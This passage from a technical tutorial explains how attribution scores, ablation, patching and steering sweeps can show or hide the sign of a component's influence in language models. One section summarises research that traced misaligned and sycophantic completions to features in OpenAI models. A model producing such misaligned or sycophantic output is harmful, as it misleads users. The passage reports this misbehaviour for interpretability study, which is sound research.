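In one case, the prompt asked for a travel plan without commas, and the model Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma where " and" would have worked. The word "commas" in the prompt should have had a negative score when the comma was compared with " and", but the score was negative only in the larger Qwen3-4B.

The explanations did not depend much on which rival was chosen. For 12 of the mistakes, Tan and colleagues tried three other plausible rivals each, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens with the highest positive scores stayed the same. They didn't report whether the negative scores were equally stable. For many mistakes in mathematics, none of the scores gave a clear explanation. In one, the model had to choose a digit of 1.0175²⁰, and the researchers suspect that they would need to trace individual units to explain its choice.

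### Choosing what to compare a sample with

Samples raise the same problem as outputs. Take the small network, f(x, g) = 3·ReLU(x + 2g − 2) − ReLU(x), with g at 0. Its outputs at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, −1, −2 and 0. The score of x = 3 depends on the comparison:

| x = 3 compared with | Reference output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The average output at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
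| The output at the average of those inputs, x = 1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| The average output at x = 3 and x = 4 | +1 | −1 |

These are all *sample-relative scores*. The first row uses a single reference sample, like the baseline in integrated gradients. If that sample matches the actual one in everything except what we are studying, it is a *matched control*. The second and fourth rows use a set of references, and the third uses a group mean.

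Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced *expected gradients* for comparisons with a set of references. The score is the average of the integrated gradients over all the references:

EG_i = E[(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α·(x − x′))]

E is the average over references x′, drawn at random from the data, and positions α, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each draw needs only one slope, so using many references takes no more computation than taking many steps along a single line. In the second row of the table, the four integrated gradients are 0, 1, 2 and 0, which average +0.75.

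Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 measures of how well the scores identify important inputs. Expected gradients did better on 17, but usually by only about 2%. All 18 measures use the same synthetic data, so these 17 results are weaker evidence than 17 separate experiments would be.

With exact integration, expected gradients add up to the output minus the average output of the references. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) warns that they therefore explain how a run differs from an expected forecast, not how two particular runs differ. In the small network, none of the four references has an output of −0.75, so changing the input from any one of them to x does not produce the +0.75.

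The sign of the score also doesn't show whether increasing x raises or lowers the output. At x = 1, the score against the same four references is −1 + 0.75 = −0.25. With a single baseline, we could divide the score by the change in x to get an average slope. Here the average change in x is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so dividing gives +0.5, although the slope at x = 1 is −1. The references at 2 and 3 lie above x and the one at 0 lies below it, so positive and negative changes partly cancel before we divide. Averaging the slopes for the individual references is safer and gives −0.625.

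A reference should represent the alternative we care about. According to *FRInGe*, researchers in particle physics got more meaningful attributions by averaging over background events than by using a baseline of zero. *DiffCAM* (2025) also compares an example with a reference group, but it identifies distinguishing features without using the model's predictions. It can therefore show what is unusual about an image, but not whether that part raised or lowered an output.

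Liang and colleagues build a control by replacing each token they want to explain with an end-of-sequence token. They run a language model on the original prompt and the masked copy, keep the response fixed, and divide the change in its log-probability among the masked tokens. Each nonlinear unit passes its share backward using the ratio of its change in output to its change in input. If x and g in the small network both rise from 0 to 1, the total inside h₁ rises from −2 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ⅓. The score of x is 3 × ⅓ − 1 = 0 and the score of g is 3 × ⅓ × 2 = 2. Integrated gradients gives the same scores here, but the results can differ in deeper networks. DeepLIFT uses the same ratio for such units, so this method too may give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

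They tested the scores by masking the highest-ranked tokens first and recording how quickly the response's log-probability fell. On Qwen3-8B, their method was the best of seven on 10 of 13 tasks. This result supports the method's positive scores more than its negative ones. Masking a token that opposes the response should make the response more likely, but the test replaces every rise in the log-probability curve with a flat line, so it can't detect the increase.

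Reinforcement learning uses a group mean for a similar purpose. An action's *advantage*, as Liang and colleagues point out, is the average difference between its return and that of an action the model would otherwise have chosen. If an action leads to an average return of 5 and the model's usual choices lead to 7, its advantage is −2, even though its return is positive.

### Subtracting one score from another

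We can also calculate a score separately on two samples and subtract one from the other. In the small network with g at 0, gradient times input gives x a score of +5 at x = 2.5 and +6 at x = 3. The difference of +1 is exactly the change in output from x = 2.5 to x = 3, although neither score equals the change in output from x = 0. Both scores leave out the same contribution from the bias of h₁, so the error cancels when we subtract.

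The cancellation works because h₁ is on in both samples. At x = 1, h₁ is off and gradient times input is −1. The score at 2.5 minus the score at 1 is therefore +6, although the output is −1 at both points. Subtracting scores helps most when the samples are similar enough that the same units are on in both.

### A repeated name with a positive score

Chen and colleagues show why a control can be necessary. Their method, UNPACK, scores paths for a single prompt. It treats every attention head and MLP layer as a lookup that selects from stored values. It holds the selections, which are a head's attention weights and an MLP layer's unit activations, fixed as computed on the prompt.

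The calculation starts at the output, where each component gets a *credit* equal to its direct contribution to the target's centered logit, or to the difference between two logits. It then divides a head's credit among the tokens the head read from, and an MLP layer's credit among its units, in proportion to what each supplied. It divides each of these shares again among the earlier components that contributed to it. For a head, a third goes to the components that contributed to the values it copied, and two thirds go to those that determined where it attended. This repeats until all the credit reaches the input tokens.

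Dividing credit in proportion to contributions produces very large shares when the contributions nearly cancel. If two components contribute +8 and −7.9 to a total of 0.1, they receive 80 and −79 times the credit being divided. UNPACK therefore divides by at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions, here 12.72, which gives shares of about 0.63 and −0.62. When Chen and colleagues removed this limit, the token rankings were about as good as chance.

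The UNPACK paper reports that its "interaction score" predicts the effect of ablation, with rank correlations within layers of 0.72 to 0.96 across five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each ablation removed one component's output from the input to all later attention heads, or to all later MLP layers. The effect was the resulting rise in the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The interaction score is separate from UNPACK's signed credits. It measures the size of one component's input to another and has no sign, so the correlations are good evidence that UNPACK's connections matter, but they don't test whether its signed credits are right.

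The test on input tokens doesn't show whether UNPACK measures signed influence either. On GPT-2 small, UNPACK scored 0.085 and Information Flow Routes, an older method, scored 0.084, while a random ranking gets about 0. The scores that Information Flow Routes assigns are never negative and don't depend on which token is the target, so a method can do well on this test without measuring signed influence.

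The most informative experiment used prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Alice". The second "Bob" received positive credit for predicting "Bob" over "Alice", equal to 7.3% of the prompt's total positive credit. We might expect its credit to be negative, because earlier patching experiments had shown that the second "Bob" triggers a set of heads that suppress "Bob" as the answer.

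The credit is positive because the same token also has other effects. A name in the prompt tends to make the model repeat that name, and a token in that position may get some credit whatever name it is. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues used matched prompts with three different names, so that nothing triggered the suppression. They measured the third name's credit for predicting itself, which shows plain copying, and for predicting another name, which shows the effect of position alone:

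| Method | Repeated name | Plain copying | Position alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | +7.3 | +23.9 | +8.7 |
| AttnLRP | +2.1 | +54.5 | −4.3 |
| CP-LRP | +26.2 | +73.9 | +2.5 |

CP-LRP is a version of relevance propagation that ignores effects on attention. All three methods give the repeated name positive credit, but much less than plain copying would. With UNPACK, the repetition lowers the credit by 16.6 percentage points, to slightly below the level for position alone.

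The comparison is also more consistent between models than the raw credit is. These are UNPACK's results for the Pythia models:

| Parameters | Repeated name | Plain copying | Position alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | +1.5 | +30.9 | +14.1 |
| 410 million | −18.1 | +19.9 | +1.9 |
| 1.4 billion | −39.6 | +15.5 | +4.4 |
| 2.8 billion | +3.4 | +32.5 | +5.1 |
| 6.9 billion | −29.3 | +14.7 | +4.1 |

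The repeated name's credit is negative in three models and positive in two, but it is lower than both controls in all five. Someone who looked only at the signs might conclude that the models handle repeated names in opposite ways.

The size of the difference is harder to interpret. Each figure is a percentage of the positive credit on its own prompts, so a change in that total would change the percentage even if the name's credit stayed the same. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that no correct value is known to compare with.

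The matched prompts also helped with a problem in the rankings of components, which was that first-layer heads received high credit whether or not a name was repeated. For the heads that suppress the repeated name, one first-layer head supplied 10.8% of the credit on the original prompts and 14.7% on the controls. A fourth-layer head that detects repeated tokens supplied 4.4% on the original prompts and 0.2% on the controls. The first-layer head looks more than twice as important to the task by raw credit, but only the fourth-layer head's credit depends on the repetition.

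Chen and colleagues compare the first-layer heads to a bias term. The way UNPACK divides credit may add to the effect. If a component adds the same amount to a head's attention score for every token, the softmax cancels it and the head's attention doesn't change, but UNPACK still gives the component credit for that amount.

### Comparing completions with and without a behavior

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared pairs of completions to find the features behind unwanted behavior in OpenAI's models. They took a prompt to which a model sometimes responds badly and sometimes well, and sampled one bad completion C and one good completion C′. For each feature, they estimated how much its activation on the prompt had raised the probability of each completion, and took the difference.

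The estimate for one completion is a slope multiplied by a change from a group mean:

score = (slope of ln p(C) in the feature) × (activation − average activation)

The average covers a large set of other prompts. Both completions follow the same prompt, so the feature has the same activation in both cases. Subtracting the two scores therefore gives

(slope of ln p(C) − ln p(C′)) × (activation − average activation)

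Dupre la Tour and Mossing apply Yin and Neubig's contrast to whole completions instead of single tokens, and combine it with a comparison to a group mean. They average the result over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs of completions.

They tested it on two models. OpenAI had trained the first to give inaccurate health information, and it then misbehaved in other ways too. The second sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs for the first model and 148 for the second. For each model, they selected the 100 highest-scoring features out of about 2 million. They then steered the model with each feature, adding or subtracting its direction while the model wrote, and had GPT-5 grade the responses.

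For comparison, they selected another 100 features whose activations differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution could steer a model toward or away from the behavior, and their average effect was larger. This is a fairly weak baseline, because a difference in activation doesn't have to affect the behavior. A harder test would compare attribution using the contrast with attribution on the bad completions alone.

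The same feature came first in both cases. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misaligned responses by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%, the largest effects of any feature tested. It is most active on heated political writing, and the tokens most closely aligned with it include "outrage" and "screaming".

A feature that opposes the behavior gets a positive score if it is weaker than usual on the prompt. So, as with other scores measured from a baseline, a high score doesn't always mean that strengthening the feature would encourage the behavior. We need the sign of the slope to decide which way to steer.

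The estimate also relies on a single slope, as attribution patching does, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that it has the same weakness when an output has leveled off.

### What a contrast leaves out

A contrast removes whatever the two sides share, including things the model needs. In "Can you stop the dog from", the word "from" rules out verbs without "-ing". It may raise the logits of "barking" and "crying" equally and so score zero in a comparison between them. But without it, both words might be unlikely outputs.

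The same applies to components. The first-layer heads got similar credit on the prompts with and without a repeated name, so they drop out of the comparison, which identifies what is specific to handling repeated names. Early components can still be important for predicting text in general. When Chen and colleagues stopped the token vectors at the start of the network from reaching the MLP layers directly, perplexity rose by more than 1,000 in every Pythia model.

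Tan and colleagues could not find a suitable rival token for 37% to 68% of the mistakes they collected, depending on the type of task. They required the rival to lead the model to a correct answer, which a weak model may be unable to reach from any single token. A looser requirement would cover more mistakes but make it less clear what the rival represents.

Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should choose a number above 32. They had no matched prompt that removed the task, because changing the first year still leaves the model with a later year to find. Earlier patching experiments had identified four groups of connections for this task. In UNPACK's rankings, the best component of each group had a median rank between 4 and 10. Removing the token vectors and the first layer from the rankings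 improved these medians to between 2 and 3.5. But without a control, the researchers could not check whether the removed credit was unrelated to the task.

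## Checking the sign by changing the input or the activation

An attribution score predicts how the output would respond to a change. We can test the prediction by making the change, running the network again and comparing the outputs. For a hidden unit or an attention head, this means changing its activation during the run. *Ablation* removes the activation, usually by setting it to zero or to an average. *Patching* replaces it with its value from another input.

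A single test gives the exact signed influence for one change on one sample. A more general statement needs a series of tests:

1. State the change, the output to measure, and what stays fixed.
2. Write down the sign that the score predicts.
3. Make the change and record the new output.
4. Repeat with smaller and larger changes in both directions.
5. Repeat on other samples.
6. Report how often the measured sign matched the prediction, and how large the effects were.

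The output should be a logit, a probability or a difference between two logits. A change in the loss is not enough because, like helpfulness, it doesn't show whether a logit rose or fell.

Testing only the inputs or components with the highest scores reveals scores that are too high, but misses important components with scores near zero. Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the remaining components, which gives a statistical upper limit on the size of the effects they may have missed.

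### Sweeping the size of the change

Take the small network, f(x, g) = 3·ReLU(x + 2g − 2) − ReLU(x), with g held at 0:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose we test x only by switching it off. If x starts at 4, the output falls by 2, so x seems to raise the output. If x starts at 3, the output doesn't change, so x seems irrelevant. If x starts at 2, the output rises by 2, so x seems to lower it. Each result is correct for the change tested, but only varying x over the whole range shows that the output falls until x reaches 2 and then rises.

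Reducing x from 2.5 to 2 lowers the output by 1, exactly as the path-weight score of +2 predicts. Reducing x from 2.5 to 0 raises the output by 1, but the score predicts a fall of 5, so it has the wrong sign for the larger change.

A similar reversal occurs in a trained model. The exploratory post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes a sweep of one MLP unit's activation in Gemma-2-2B, on the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Adding between 0.25 and 2 to the activation slightly increased the lead of "Austin" over "the". Larger additions sharply reduced it, as did large subtractions. Someone who tried only a large addition would have concluded that the unit reduces the lead. The gains were only about 0.1 to 0.15 logits, though, and they come from one unit on one prompt.

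The effects are much larger in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They steered Qwen3-1.7B with single features at different strengths. One feature is most active on text in which the model denies having personal thoughts or emotions. Another is most active on text about humans creating art. The table shows how often the responses contained a disclaimer when they steered with the first feature, and philosophical vocabulary when they steered with the second:

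| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Philosophical vocabulary | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

Pushing the disclaimer feature in either direction made disclaimers less common, so its effect has no single sign. The art feature's effect has a fairly consistent direction.

Disclaimers may have fallen partly because steering damaged the text. At +500, only 12 of 96 responses passed a check for repetitive wording, compared with 89 without steering. For another feature, the damage seems to explain the whole reversal. Its philosophical vocabulary almost disappeared at +1000, but 89% of the responses at that strength were loops or jumbled words. A sweep should therefore also measure whether the output still makes sense.

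It should also mark the natural range of activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that steering usually has interesting effects only outside that range, perhaps because related features normally activate together and steering changes only one. At 100 times a feature's highest observed activation, the model typically breaks down and may repeat one token indefinitely. A sign that appears only at such strengths is weak evidence of what the feature does on ordinary text.

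### Repeating the test on other samples

An average effect can have the intended sign even if many individual effects don't. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), researchers extracted directions from examples of a behavior and added them to a model's activations to encourage that behavior. With every type of training prompt, the average shifted as intended, but 29% to 43% of samples moved the opposite way. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had reported that almost half the inputs in many datasets moved the wrong way. Much of the variation depended on how the prompt presented the answer options. In the small network, g has the same role because it determines the sign without being part of the change.

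*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) defines three useful summary measures for sweeps: the share of changes that move the target in the requested direction, the share of sweeps in which the response increases at every step, and the rank correlation between the strength of the change and the response.

The correlation should not be used alone. For the sweep of x from 0 to 4, it is about +0.46, which suggests a moderately positive effect, although the output falls over the first half of the range. The share of correct signs should be reported with a measure of effect size. If an input raises the output by 0.1 on 90 samples and lowers it by 5 on the other 10, a positive prediction is right 90% of the time, but the average effect is −0.41.

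### Choosing the replacement value

"Removing" an activation always means replacing it with something. Suppose x is 2.5 in the small network, g is 0, and the values of x in the data are 0, 1, 2 and 3:

| Replacement for x | Change in the output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | +1 | What if x were 0? |
| The mean, 1.5 | −0.5 | What if x had its average value? |
| A random sample's value | +0.25 on average | What if x came from some other sample? |
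| A chosen sample's value, 2 | −1 | What if x had the value it has in that sample? |

If the output rises when x is replaced, the actual value of x was lowering the output relative to the replacement. The sign is not the same in all four rows, even though they use the same network and starting point.

Zero is a natural replacement value for a ReLU unit, which is often off, but less so for an attention head, whose output may never be close to zero. The mean may also be a value that no input produces. A value from another sample is one the component can take, but it may not fit with the other current activations. For a question about one specific difference, such as singular versus plural, the best replacement comes from a matched control.

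Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They used pairs of statements that differ in one detail, so that one is true and the other false. On their scale, +1 is a component's actual activation, −1 is its activation on the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between. A replacement value v has the dose

λ = 2·(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint of the two activations and Δ is the partner's activation minus the actual one.

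Suppose a unit's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Measured from the midpoint of 2, its signal is +1 for "true" and −1 for "false". Setting the activation to zero on the true statement multiplies the signal by −2 (a dose of −2), which moves it past the value for "false". On the false statement the dose is +2, so the signal for "false" doubles. Setting the activation to 2 would remove the signal in both cases. The mean activation over a balanced dataset is close to the midpoint on average, but it can be far from the midpoint of an individual pair.

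### Testing one route at a time

Changing an activation normally affects everything that comes after it, so the result is a total effect. A path weight describes one route, and the matching test is *path patching*. In the small network, we can give h₁ and h₂ separate copies of x and change only one copy. With g at 0 and x going from 2.5 to 0, the results are:

| Copy of x that changes | Change predicted by the path weight | Measured change |
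|---|---|---|
| Into h₁ | −7.5 | −1.5 |
| Into h₂ | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Both | −5 | +1 |

Each path weight has the right sign for its own path, but their sum has the wrong sign because h₁ turns off partway through the change, so the path through it contributes much less than its weight implies.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use this copying method for arbitrary networks. For two components in a transformer, a sender and a receiver, the usual procedure is:

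1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the other prompt, and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt with the sender's activation from the other prompt. Hold the components between sender and receiver at their original values, and save the activation that the receiver would now have.
3. Run the original prompt again with only the receiver changed to this saved value, and measure the output.

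Researchers need to say which components they hold fixed. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) holds the intermediate attention heads fixed but lets the MLP layers respond, so its "direct" effects can still pass through an MLP.

The direct effect on the logits is easier to measure. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) explains that this only requires swapping the component's output in the residual stream just before the final normalization, when the swap can no longer affect the other layers' outputs. Subtracting this direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect.

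The effects of separate routes don't always add up. Suppose two routes each supply 1 to a unit that computes ReLU(total − 1.5). Its output is 0.5. Blocking either route or both reduces the output to zero, so the two single-route effects add up to twice the effect of blocking both.

Path patching can also show how much an account of direct routes leaves out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a simple account of induction heads, which repeat whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They kept only the routes in that account and replaced the inputs to the others. The account scored 28%, where 0% is no better than assuming that the heads don't matter. Adding routes through more first-layer heads raised the score to 49%. The score uses absolute changes in the loss, so the researchers keep the sign when they examine individual prompts.

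### When later layers erase a contribution

*Direct logit attribution* multiplies a component's output by a token's unembedding vector to get the component's direct contribution to that token's logit. This contribution can have the right sign and still be a poor estimate of the total effect, because later layers may remove the component's output.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case in a four-layer transformer. One first-layer head adds a vector to the residual stream, and six of the eight heads in the third layer together remove about 91% of it. When the researchers stopped those six heads from reading the first head's output, most of the removal stopped. On average, the six heads canceled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution to the difference between the model's top two logits.

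The model completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and direct logit attribution gives the first-layer head a clear positive score for "bottom" over "top". But the score stayed about the same when the head received unrelated text instead, so the head wasn't using the prompt to work out the answer. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the head doesn't directly contribute to the prediction. This slightly overstates the result, because a constant push toward "bottom" is still a contribution. The erasure measurements provide the evidence that little of this push reaches the output. These results concern one head in one small model.

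### When later layers compensate

Later layers can also make up for a component's removal, which researchers call *self-repair*. In 2023, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, reported that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for individual heads:

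self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If removing a head takes away a direct contribution of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the lost contribution, so removing a head with a positive direct effect raised the correct token's logit. In those cases, the head's direct and total effects had opposite signs.

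One cause of self-repair is that the later component was already partly cancelling the earlier one. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in one GPT-2 small task to two heads that behave this way.

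Ahmad and his coauthors argue that such opposition explains self-repair more generally. In each of four language models, they found one or two MLP units responsible for over half of the model's preference between "true" and "false". They varied these units' signal and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the correct answer. Within the natural range, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

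contribution = own + γ · λ

"Own" is what the direction contributes when λ is 0, and γ is its response to the signal. If own is +1 and γ is −3, the direction contributes −2 on the original prompt and +4 when the signal is fully reversed. Of the 81 directions, 52 reliably opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses between them fairly well. In Gemma-2-9B, one unit's contribution rose from −2.1 to +3.9 over a sweep that went partly beyond natural activations. So the sign of a unit's contribution can depend on the strength of another unit's signal, even when the weights stay the same.

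The experiment covers one task with a one-word answer, so it doesn't settle whether opposition explains self-repair everywhere. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the effect of known suppressing heads from changes in all other components. When researchers ablated ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, repair totaled 0.97 logits, including 0.51 from the other components. Some of those components may also have opposed the removed heads before the ablation, so the result doesn't contradict Ahmad and colleagues. Compensation also appeared in Pythia-410M when the researchers stored the heads' weights at low precision instead of removing the heads, so it isn't only a side effect of setting activations to zero.

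Compensation makes backup components hard to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares two ways of finding eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one scored 0.60 at separating the backups from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the main heads were removed scored 0.94.

### A sign that depends on the other components

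Even without compensation, a component's effect can depend on the state of the rest of the network. In the small network, raising x from 0 to 1 changes the output by −1 when g is 0 and by +2 when g is 1. The difference of 3 is the *interaction* between x and g.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that patching in transformers has the same ambiguity. In GPT-2 small, they patched each head in both directions between prompts like the one about Alice and Bob and versions with three different names. One of the heads that copy the correct name contributed 2.58 logits when they inserted its original activation into the altered run, but only 0.29 when they replaced its activation in the original run.

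For some heads, the sign depended on whether those name-copying heads were working. The table shows how much each head added to the correct name's lead over the other name:

| Head | Name-copying heads intact | Name-copying heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, head 2 | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| Layer 11, head 2 | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | −1.25 | +0.27 |

The sign can also reverse for large groups of heads. The 118 heads outside the known circuit added 1.44 to the lead when the circuit was intact and subtracted 1.08 when it was ablated. Ablating all 144 heads therefore reduced the lead less than ablating only the 26 in the circuit.

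Using more similar prompts reduces the ambiguity. With three different names in the altered prompt, the rank correlation between the two directions of patching was 0.51 across heads. When the altered prompt only swapped the two names, the correlation was 0.92. But swapping the names leaves a repeated name in both prompts, so the comparison can miss heads that detect the repetition. Patching in both directions and reporting both signs is better than choosing prompts that make the signs agree.

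### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention can produce a combination of activations that no input would. The model's output may then show little about how the component behaves on ordinary text.

Normalization can add to the problem, because removing a component also changes the divisor. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a last-layer head in Pythia-160M could raise the correct token's logit for this reason alone, even when the head's direct effect was positive. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization fixed, although holding it fixed leaves out part of the head's total effect. Comparing two logits is a useful check, because the rescaling can't change which is higher.

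Patching a single direction within a component carries another risk. For example, a component might have three hidden values, (x, x, 0), where x is either 1 or −1, with output weights of 1, 0 and 2. The output always equals x and comes entirely from the first value. The second value varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the third could affect the output but is always zero.

If we patch an input with x = 1 from one with x = −1, along the direction that combines the second and third hidden values equally, the hidden values become (1, 0, −1) and the output changes from 1 to −1. The patch changes the output by activating a dormant route, so the change does not show where the network stores x. If we instead copy each of the second and third values, the hidden values become (1, −1, 0) and the output stays at 1.

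Researchers found a similar direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small outside the known circuit for the task with two names. Patching the whole layer increased the correct name's lead by about 0.4, while patching only that direction reduced it by about 1.3. They also found an effective direction after giving the layer random weights, which suggests that a search can succeed in a layer that has learned nothing about the task.

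They called this an interpretability illusion, but Ahmad and colleagues mention that others dispute that description. A published reply argues that the definition would also count some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, and that the examples in real models result from how the researchers trained and tested their directions. The disagreement is mostly about what the patch explains. The patch does change the output, but this alone doesn't show that the network uses the same route without the intervention.

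### What each score allows us to say

The numbers in this table refer to the small network at x = 2.5 and g = 0, except for the Garson percentage, which depends only on the weights:

| Score or test | Sentence it supports | Sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Path-weight score: +2 | If every unit were linear, raising x by 1 would raise the output by 2. | Raising x raises the output. |
| Garson percentage: 67% | This formula assigns x 67% of the importance. | x raises the output. |
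| Positive virtual weight between features | Directly, the earlier feature raises the later one's total. | The earlier feature makes the later one more active. |
| ERA near zero | The direct link contributes little on average while the later feature is active. | The link never matters. |
| Slope: +2 | Raising x slightly from 2.5 raises the output. | The output is higher than it would be at x = 0. |
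| Gradient times input: +5 | With the gates frozen, the term for x is +5. | Setting x to 0 would lower the output by 5. |
| Positive edge in an attribution graph | On this prompt, with attention frozen, the source raises the target's total. | The source raises the model's output. |
| Integrated gradients from x = 0: −1 | Moving x from 0 to 2.5 lowers the output by 1. | Raising x above 2.5 lowers the output. |
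| Integrated gradients or Shapley value when several inputs change | This is the input's share of the joint change under this rule. | Changing this input alone would have this effect. |
| Expected gradients | This is the input's share of the difference from the average reference output. | Raising this input would move the output in this direction. |
| Positive contrastive score | The feature favors the target over this rival. | The feature makes the target more likely. |
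| Ablation of x to zero: +1 | Replacing 2.5 with 0 raises the output by 1. | x always lowers the output. |
| Path patching through h₁, from 2.5 to 0: −1.5 | Through h₁ alone, this change lowers the output by 1.5. | Changing x from 2.5 to 0 lowers the output. |
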